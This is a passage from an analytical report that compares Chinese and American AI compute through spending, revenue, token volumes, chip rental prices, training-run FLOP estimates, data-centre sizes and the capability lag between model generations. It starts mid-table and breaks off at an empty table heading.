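| Tencent | 7.8 |
| Baidu | 1.7 |

ByteDance is a private company, but Bloomberg reported that it plans to spend up to $70 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would together spend $78 billion over four quarters at the June rate. Adding ByteDance's maximum gives $148 billion, which is within Moody's range.

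The research firm Rhodium Group finds nearly the same gap. It estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Whether China is catching up is less clear. Rhodium put US data-centre investment in 2025 at about ten times China's, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). But The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that the Chinese investment bank CICC put big US technology companies' spending that year at only six times that of their Chinese counterparts.

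Spending can rise without buying much more compute. In the first seven months of 2026, the value of China's integrated-circuit imports rose by 58 percent, but BOFIT puts the increase in volume at around 8 percent. Some of the difference may come from a shift to better chips, but memory prices also rose sharply.

When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, capital spending also counts those chips as investment by their owners, although the demand is Chinese. Data-centre leases cause a similar problem. The six US companies have committed about $1.2 trillion to them, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started.

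Another mistake is to add government plans to company spending. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had announced that total in January 2025, as a projection of all the investment the programme would generate. The total averages 400 billion yuan a year, less than half of what Rhodium expects companies to invest in 2026, and the two totals probably overlap.

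### Model revenue

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table gives annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue times twelve.

| Developer | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 |
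| MiniMax | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 to 1 |

DeepSeek's figure is a range because Rhodium puts it at $0.5 billion, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026), while Epoch AI puts it at about $1 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and leave out AI's contribution to their other businesses.

Revenue is growing fast in both countries. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai's rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

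But revenue equals use multiplied by price, and Chinese prices are much lower. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, calculated a standardised average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models in 2026 and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). The foreign price is nearly nine times the Chinese one. If that ratio applied to everything the developers sell, a revenue ratio of ten would imply that the two American companies sold only about 14 percent more than the six Chinese ones. The true difference in use could be much larger or smaller, because an average of prices doesn't show how much of each model people buy. Still, the revenue gap doesn't show that Chinese companies need only a tenth of the compute.

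Free use adds to demand for compute without adding to revenue. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, puts the number of monthly users of ByteDance's Doubao app at about 380 million. About 6 percent of MiniMax's users paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5 percent of ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT's standard subscription costs $20 a month, while Z.ai charges about 79 yuan ($12).

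A developer that publishes its weights also loses revenue to other companies that run its models. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, while total use of the model rose by 17 percent. The demand for compute had moved to other operators' chips, some of which may be outside China.

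### Token counts

China's government publishes an estimate of how many tokens the country's models process each day:

| Date | Tokens a day (trillion) |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 |
| Start of 2025 | More than 1 |
| End of 2025 | 100 |
| March 2026 | More than 140 |
| June 2026 | About 500 |

The figures up to March come from the National Data Administration, and the June figure comes from CAICT. CAICT calls 500 trillion nearly four times the December level, which implies that December was at least 125 trillion rather than 100 trillion. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, notes that no independent data were available to verify the official series.

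The series may have gaps. Caixin Global (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao alone exceeded 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If that figure and the national total were both right and covered the same kinds of use, ByteDance would have had about 86 percent of the total, which is hard to believe given the size of Alibaba and Tencent. Part of the jump between March and June could therefore come from wider reporting.

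Forecasts go out of date quickly at this rate of growth. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) appeared in September. At June's rate, the second half of the year alone would come to 92 quadrillion tokens, and the first half would add at least 18 quadrillion, bringing the year's total to about 110 quadrillion or more.

To turn tokens into chips, an analyst can use

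H100e = tokens per second × 2 × active weights ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

where active weights are those the model uses for each token. 500 trillion tokens a day is about 5.8 billion a second. With 30 billion active weights and chips running at 20 percent of their 8-bit peak,

5.8 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 10^10 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.2) ≈ 870,000 H100e

or roughly a third of China's compute. Both assumptions are guesses, and with 10 billion active weights the answer would be 290,000. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, make the count harder to interpret because they read the same context again and again. An operator can often store the results of the first reading and skip most of the arithmetic afterwards. On the other hand, operators need spare chips for the busiest hours.

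The United States has no official count of tokens processed. Google's developer services process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), or about 46 trillion a day. This figure isn't comparable with China's 500 trillion because it covers only one company and excludes the Gemini app and Google Search.

### Prices and rationing

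A shortage should raise the price of renting chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024 because supply grew even faster than booming demand. The trend reversed in 2026. By May, Epoch AI reported that prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1's 300,000 H100e, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each H100e, or $2.85 if it paid for twice as much compute.

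To compare a purchase price in China with these rents, divide it by the hours of work the chips will do. A $900,000 server with eight H200s, running without a break for four years, costs

$900,000 ÷ (8 × 35,040 hours) ≈ $3.20 per chip per hour

before electricity, buildings and staff. An American customer in 2024 could rent an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed, for about a dollar less with all of those included.

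Some companies ration compute instead of raising prices until demand matches supply. *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that Moonshot nearly reached the limit of its servers after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity. American companies are short of compute too. Google's chief executive said that developers used Gemini 4 Argon heavily despite limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

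A pause like Moonshot's shows that demand exceeded supply at the price the company charged, but not by how much. Moonshot's pause also came just after a launch, when many people try a model once, so some of that demand may have been temporary. Waiting lists give a number but often exaggerate it. A buyer who needs 1,000 chips and joins three suppliers' lists adds 3,000 to the total. Chinese companies' orders for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards could be inflated in the same way.

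Chinese token prices nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026 while use grew several-fold, which suggests a shortage of compute. CAICT's speed measurements suggest the opposite. An operator short of chips can put more users on each one, which slows the answers, but Chinese models produced an average of 78 tokens a second in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025. Better software or smaller models could explain the increase even in a shortage.

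### Training, experiments and inference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11 percent. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI used 14 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's compute. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other cloud customers' work.

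Two methods support the OpenAI figure. Its disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts gives 1.74 million H100e, and its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million. The spending method is easy to misuse because dividing a year's spending by the hourly price gives only the average compute for that year. At $2 an hour, $16.3 billion pays for about 930,000 H100e all year, but OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, so it had far more by December.

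There is much less evidence on how developers divide their compute. Most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training. It can do so partly because other companies run its models for most paying customers. By contrast, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of the company's compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

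Developers don't publish how they divide research compute between experiments and final training runs, but a rough calculation suggests that experiments take most of it. With 1.7 million H100e at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, OpenAI could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published compute estimate, in about eight and a half days. Unless OpenAI's own final runs are many times larger, most of its research compute over a year must go to experiments, failed runs and generating training data.

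Chinese official statistics compare the data used for AI training and inference, which is only weak evidence of how much compute each uses. *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (Tang, 2026) reports that inference used 101 exabytes of data in 2025, slightly more than training for the first time. But a training token takes about three times as much arithmetic as an inference token, because training also involves calculating corrections to the weights. Training would therefore still have used about three-quarters of the compute if bytes translated evenly into tokens. Even that estimate is unreliable, because the number of bytes depends heavily on the type of data, and an hour of video takes up far more than a long book.

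Inference competes with training whenever both need the same chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e and uses 40,000 to answer users. A year later it has 150,000, but its users want three times as many tokens:

| | Total | Inference | Left for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| A year later, same compute per token | 150,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| A year later, half the compute per token | 150,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |

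The developer's research compute halves in one case and grows by half in the other, with the same chips and users. The developer can also protect research by raising prices, pausing subscriptions or moving inference to weaker chips, as Beijing wants Chinese companies to do. American developers can also spend their inference revenue on more chips. The leading developers still control less than half of the world's compute, so American developers can outbid other users for the rest. A Chinese developer with the same revenue growth may find no chips to buy.

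### The idle data centres of 2024

Many Chinese data centres stood empty in 2024. Pan reports in *Tech war* that more than 250 data centres had opened or were under construction by June 2024. Local governments wanted to stimulate their economies, and some built centres that were far from the big cities or too small for the main customers. Many projects also had tacit orders to prefer Chinese chips, which were harder to connect into large clusters and ran only certain models.

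In that period, a government research centre found that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their computing resources. The figure covers central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers, so it doesn't show how busy AI chips were.

The glut is poor evidence about demand today because demand was still small in 2024. China's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day at the start of that year, a five-thousandth of the June 2026 figure. An official at the same centre said demand was limited because large models had no "killer applications" yet.

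A country can have idle chips and a shortage at the same time. If 40,000 of its 100,000 chips are in small, remote sites that nobody wants to use, average use is at most 60 percent, even if customers are queuing for the other 60,000. An analyst needs to know which chips are idle before treating low average use as a sign of weak demand.

Electricity use helps show whether new capacity is running. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) reports that China's internet data services have used over 40 percent more electricity so far in 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Official AI capacity roughly tripled between June 2025 and July 2026, to 2.45 × 10^21 operations per second. These figures are consistent if AI used about a fifth of that electricity in 2025 and other use stayed flat. But if the capacity figure is again at 16 bits, it converts to about 2.5 million H100e. That is well above the 1.8 million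 that ChinaTalk's April figures imply excluding rented chips, so part of the tripling may come from wider reporting or inflated ratings.

### Are chips or money the limit?

Chinese companies may spend less because they can't get chips, or because they lack the revenue and capital to pay for them. If supply is the limit, companies should pay well above the world price for the chips they can get, whereas if money is the limit, suppliers should have trouble selling chips at ordinary prices.

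A lack of money may limit Chinese demand for compute. Chinese AI companies' revenue is a tenth of the American leaders'. Private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) attributes the low investment to a long property slump and weak domestic demand, which have reduced Chinese companies' expected profits. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also have less room to increase spending. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

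But American companies have kept investing despite negative cash flow. Alphabet's cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it raised its capital spending to $51.4 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Chinese cloud companies still have large net cash reserves, in Moody's view, though they can't borrow as cheaply as American ones. Chinese start-ups can also raise money much more easily than before. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025.

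Chinese companies also don't seem to hold investment down to match their revenue. Rhodium puts Chinese infrastructure spending at $139 billion, which is 13 times its $10.7 billion estimate of Chinese model revenue. The American ratio is about 8. These ratios are rough because the data centres also do other work, but a simple shortage of revenue would produce a lower ratio in China than in America.

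The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that a lack of chips limits the largest Chinese companies more than a lack of money. They pay far more for H200 servers than they did a year ago, and Moonshot turned away paying customers. A lack of chips can also lead to a lack of money, because a developer that can't serve new subscribers earns less and has less to invest.

If the export controls ended, Chinese companies' lower spending would still limit their compute. The five largest American owners have about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies, or about 8 times as much if smuggled chips are included. If American companies spent six times as much in 2025, as CICC estimates, lower spending accounts for most of the gap. The remaining factor of about 1.4 to 2.3 would mean that Chinese companies get less compute per dollar. That factor probably understates the effect of the chip shortage, because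 companies that can't find chips also spend less.

The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could provide a better test. If there really are 600,000, worth about $18 billion, they would cost 13 percent of what Chinese companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. If Beijing let them in and companies bought them all without cutting other orders, then a lack of money had not been holding back their purchases.

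## From a country's chips to its largest training runs

A country's total compute is a poor guide to the largest model it can train, because no developer can put all of it into one run. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. At 40 percent utilisation, that compute could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five days. But the largest Chinese run estimated below, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, probably used less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute.

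Many companies share a country's chips, and each uses some of its share to serve users. The rest may be spread across several sites and consist of chips that don't work together. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, explains that chips from different Chinese designers use different software, links and number formats, so a developer can't join them into one tightly synchronised cluster. The developer can still run experiments on one designer's chips and reserve another's for the main training run.

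The table goes from the national stock to a single run. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Step | Share kept | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| National total | | 2,800,000 |
| Owned or rented by one leading developer | 10% | 280,000 |
| Not needed to serve users | 50% | 140,000 |
| Of one compatible type | 60% | 84,000 |
| At one site, or at sites with fast enough links | 50% | 42,000 |

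In 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, 42,000 H100e would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. The estimate multiplies four shares together, so overestimating each by 50 percent would make the result five times too high.

Experiments also use compute, and Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the total used to develop a model.

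### The largest sites

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. By this definition, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. These are some of the record holders:

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
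| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

Huawei's data centre in Horinger reached about 81,000 H100e in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The US record was at that level two years earlier.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. In June, Epoch AI listed Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e. A later copy of Epoch AI's data on the website Globaia lists 213,211 H20s there, equal to only about 32,000 H100e, so Epoch AI has probably revised its estimate. However, those H20s have as much memory bandwidth for decoding as about 250,000 H100s.

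A Chinese developer may also find a larger site abroad. Epoch AI put the DayOne data centre in Nusajaya, Malaysia, at 280,000 H100e in April 2026, but doesn't name a user. A Chinese company that rented a third of the site would have had more compute than all of Horinger. Since November, however, the operator would need a licence for new chips to serve such a company.

China may have larger sites that researchers haven't found. Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites in September, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page.

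### What Horinger could train

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI also used the cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of four buildings, one of them not yet running, at 286 megawatts. That is close to the substation's 304 megawatts and the backup generators' 230, which supports the power estimate more than the chip count. The chip count also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the racks are 76 percent full, the reported rate for the area. If they were completely full, there would be about a third more chips.

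The site's peak is 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. But the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, according to Cunningham, so a developer would normally train at 16 bits and half that speed. At the speed that SemiAnalysis gives for these chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, 105,000 of them would reach about 0.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. In 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, the whole site could perform

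0.8 × 10^20 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

or about half of Grok 4's total.

That result assumes that all three buildings can work as one cluster. Epoch AI doesn't assume that the buildings of a site share a network, and one of these is in a separate zone to the west. The 35 percent utilisation may also be too high. Cunningham uses 30 percent for Ascend chips while they are working, which is the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 of them. He then assumes that a large cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time, which lowers overall utilisation to between 12 and 22.5 percent.

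| Chips used | Precision | Overall utilisation | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 8-bit | 35% | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| Whole site | 16-bit | 35% | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Whole site | 16-bit | 12–22.5% | 0.8–1.6 × 10^26 |
| Two southern buildings (62,000 H100e) | 16-bit | 35% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Newest building (40,000 H100e) | 16-bit | 35% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Newest building | 16-bit | 12–22.5% | 0.4–0.8 × 10^26 |

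The 8-bit row is unrealistic for these chips, but the other rows still differ by a factor of six. Even the lowest of them is higher than any estimate below for a Chinese model, so Horinger has enough chips for a larger training run than any of those models had, if one developer could use a whole building and keep it working. Epoch AI names Huawei as the chips' owner but doesn't name a user.

None of the models below could have been trained in a 100-day run on the whole site. The newest building was operating by 18 August 2026, so a run that began that day would have ended on 26 November.

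### Estimating a run from weights and tokens

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, an analyst can estimate the compute without knowing anything about the chips:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per active weight, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Developers usually call weights "parameters".

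DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test because DeepSeek's technical report also gives the chip-hours. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours for this stage, or about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. Dividing the compute by the time gives

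3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip

which is 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, so the second percentage is the more accurate measure of efficiency. Both are plausible, so the published figures fit together.

This check catches large errors but not small ones. If DeepSeek had used a tenth of the reported hours, its chips would have run at 173 percent of their 8-bit peak, which is impossible. If it had used half the hours, they would have run at 35 percent, which is high but possible.

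The usual mistake is to use all of a model's weights, which would make the estimate for V3 18 times too high. The formula also leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It doesn't include experiments, failed runs or post-training, which refines the model afterwards.

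### Estimates for Chinese and American models

The table's estimates for Chinese models and for Meta's Llama use the formula. The inputs for the 2024 and 2025 models and GLM-5 come from the developers' technical reports.

| Model | Released | Active weights (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
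| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | December 2025 | 15 | 27 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 48–88 (assumed) | 32 | 0.9–1.7 × 10^25 |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 2026 | 48 | 35 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 | 35 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |
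| Llama 3.1 405B (US) | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 × 10^26 |

Tom's Hardware reports that V4-Pro's pre-training corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens. The range for its active weights assumes that it uses between 3 percent (as LongCat does) and 5.5 percent (as V3 does) of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

The K3 estimate is less certain because Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used. Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion as LongCat and gets a slightly higher result, 2.4 × 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens the formula gives 1.2 × 10^25, and with 60 trillion it gives 3.7 × 10^25.

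The training compute of the newest Qwen, GLM and MiMo flagships is unknown, as is that of the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The American companies probably use more compute than Grok 4 did, since they now have much larger clusters, but they publish neither weights nor token counts.

Grok 4 took about 23 times as much compute as the central estimate for K3, a model released a year later. The true ratio may be smaller, because Grok 4's total probably includes a lot of reinforcement learning, while the K3 estimate covers only pre-training. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, the ratio for pre-training would be about 11. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That falls between the two ratios, although it may not refer to single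 runs.

### Growth over time

Epoch AI's database of notable models is the main source for comparing countries over time. In January 2025, Epoch AI reported that the training compute of the leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year elsewhere. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows by two-thirds every year.

More recent models suggest that training compute is growing at more similar rates in China and the US. Estimated compute rose 6.6-fold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, about 3.3-fold a year. It rose 24-fold, or 3.9-fold a year, in the 28 months from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Grok 4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But each rate is based on only two models, which is weak evidence of a trend, and K3's token count is a guess. The Chinese rate would be 2.3-fold a year if K3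 was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and 4.6-fold if it was trained on 60 trillion. By the central estimate, K3 used about as much compute as GPT-4, which was released more than three years earlier.

Missing data affect national totals even more, because Poleg's totals leave out every model without a compute estimate. The omissions probably understate the recent US share, since developers keep the details of the largest American runs secret, while many Chinese developers publish the figures used in the formula. A few models also dominate the total. For example, Grok 4 used about 150 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.

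A count of models doesn't show these differences in size. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so it counts DeepSeek-V3, at 33 times that threshold, the same as Grok 4, at more than 5,000 times. It counts a model from developers in two countries once for each country, whereas Poleg splits the model's compute between them.

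Cluster size is no substitute for these data. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the leading clusters grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer or using more of a cluster for one model. A forecast that assumes training runs grow only as fast as clusters may therefore be too low.

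### Did Kimi K3 train on Blackwell chips?

Developers often don't disclose which chips they used to train a model. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) searched the documents of about 4,000 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 40 percent gave no sign of the training hardware. Nvidia was by far the most common supplier among the rest, but the search treated any use of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, as strong evidence of training on Nvidia hardware. The Nvidia count may therefore include models whose documents only explain how to run them on Nvidia chips.

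For Kimi K3, the evidence comes from officials, unnamed sources and disputed contracts. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip. He added that it had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The word "likely" suggests he was more certain that Moonshot had access to the chips than of what it used them for.

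The Information then reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, from at least two Chinese cloud companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, The Information explained that no single supplier had enough chips, so engineers improved the network between separate data centres. This account places the chips in China, while Kratsios's places some of them in Thailand, but both could be true.

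Moonshot would need only about 7,300 H100e, or 2,900 B300s, to perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation. That is about 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so estimates of the national supply can't rule the claim out. But if 2,900 B300s were enough, it is surprising that no Chinese cloud company could provide them. Perhaps these companies hold Blackwells only in small lots, or perhaps K3 took more compute than the formula suggests or trained in much less than 100 days.

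Bloomberg's November report that Moonshot had rented B300s in China is weaker evidence about K3. Moonshot disputes the documents, which describe 32 servers (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips each, the servers would provide about 650 H100e, and training K3 on them would take three years. The contracts also date from August, after K3's release (The Standard, *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). They valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about 350 percent above the American price, which suggests that Blackwells are available in China but scarce.

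Moonshot also looked for chips in Europe. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells. If the chips were B300s, 8,000 of them could complete a training run of K3's size in about 36 days. But two of CNBC's sources said Moonshot wanted the chips mainly for serving users, and none of its sources knew of a completed deal. A chip supplier now needs a licence if the operator will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, and such a cluster would have 36 times that amount.

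Moonshot probably had access to some Blackwells, since a US official and The Information's sources both say so, though they may be relying on the same information. There is no public evidence of how much of K3's training used these chips.

### Training on Chinese chips alone

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made the strongest claim of a large training run without Nvidia chips. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the chips were 910Bs or something similar.

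Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Spreading 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP over that time gives 6.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip, about a fifth of a 910B's 16-bit peak. That utilisation is plausible, but it isn't an independent check like the one for DeepSeek-V3, because Cunningham assumed the utilisation to calculate the chip-days. Meituan hasn't published the duration, utilisation or failure rate, and nobody outside the company has verified the claim.

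Ríos and colleagues found only one notable developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), that disclosed in its own documents that it had trained on Ascends. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of V4's training, but Huawei didn't say which stage. A Huawei-led team later said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight models on Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware points out that this doesn't show the chips can handle pre-training, which is much heavier work. Much of post-training is closer to inference, where Ascends do better. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers about three times the inference output of an Ascend 950DT, but eight to ten times its training output.

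TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training. Together they would provide about as much compute as all of Horinger. The later report that DeepSeek is training V5 on Ascends could refer to other chips or to a change of plan.

Cunningham calculates that about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run of K3's size in 90 days. At the same efficiency, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 560,000 to finish in the same time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026, even with smuggled memory. That would still be enough for several runs of K3's size at once.

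## From training compute to model capability

Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took about a twentieth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Yet most broad estimates put the best Chinese models of 2026 four to nine months behind the best American ones. This gap, called the capability lag, is the time between a leading US model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. It varies with the test, the models compared and how the analyst counts the months.

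### Turning scores into months

Chinese and US models rarely have the same score, so an analyst measuring the gap between them has to choose a US reference point. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three options: the closest US model above the Chinese one, the closest below it, or a line fitted through the scores.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how much the choice matters. It scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one number. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and its o1, released that December, scored 142.7.

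| Counting from | Lag of R1 |
|---|---|
| o1, the next model above | 1 month |
| A straight line between o1-mini and o1 | 3 months |
| o1-mini, the next model below | 4 months |

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The four-month minimum fits only the last row, so Epoch AI seems to use the counting method that gives the longest lag.

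The estimated lag also depends on which Chinese model is compared with OpenAI's o3. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, three months after o3 passed that level. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly less in December, more than seven months after o3.

A gap in points can't be converted reliably into months. According to Epoch AI, the US frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should be worth about seven months. But Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by 8 points and only four months. These findings can both be right, because when a US developer releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, while the lag in months grows only gradually until a trailing model matches it.

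### What the tests find

Two government bodies run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and later evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies to Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

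| Test | Chinese model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
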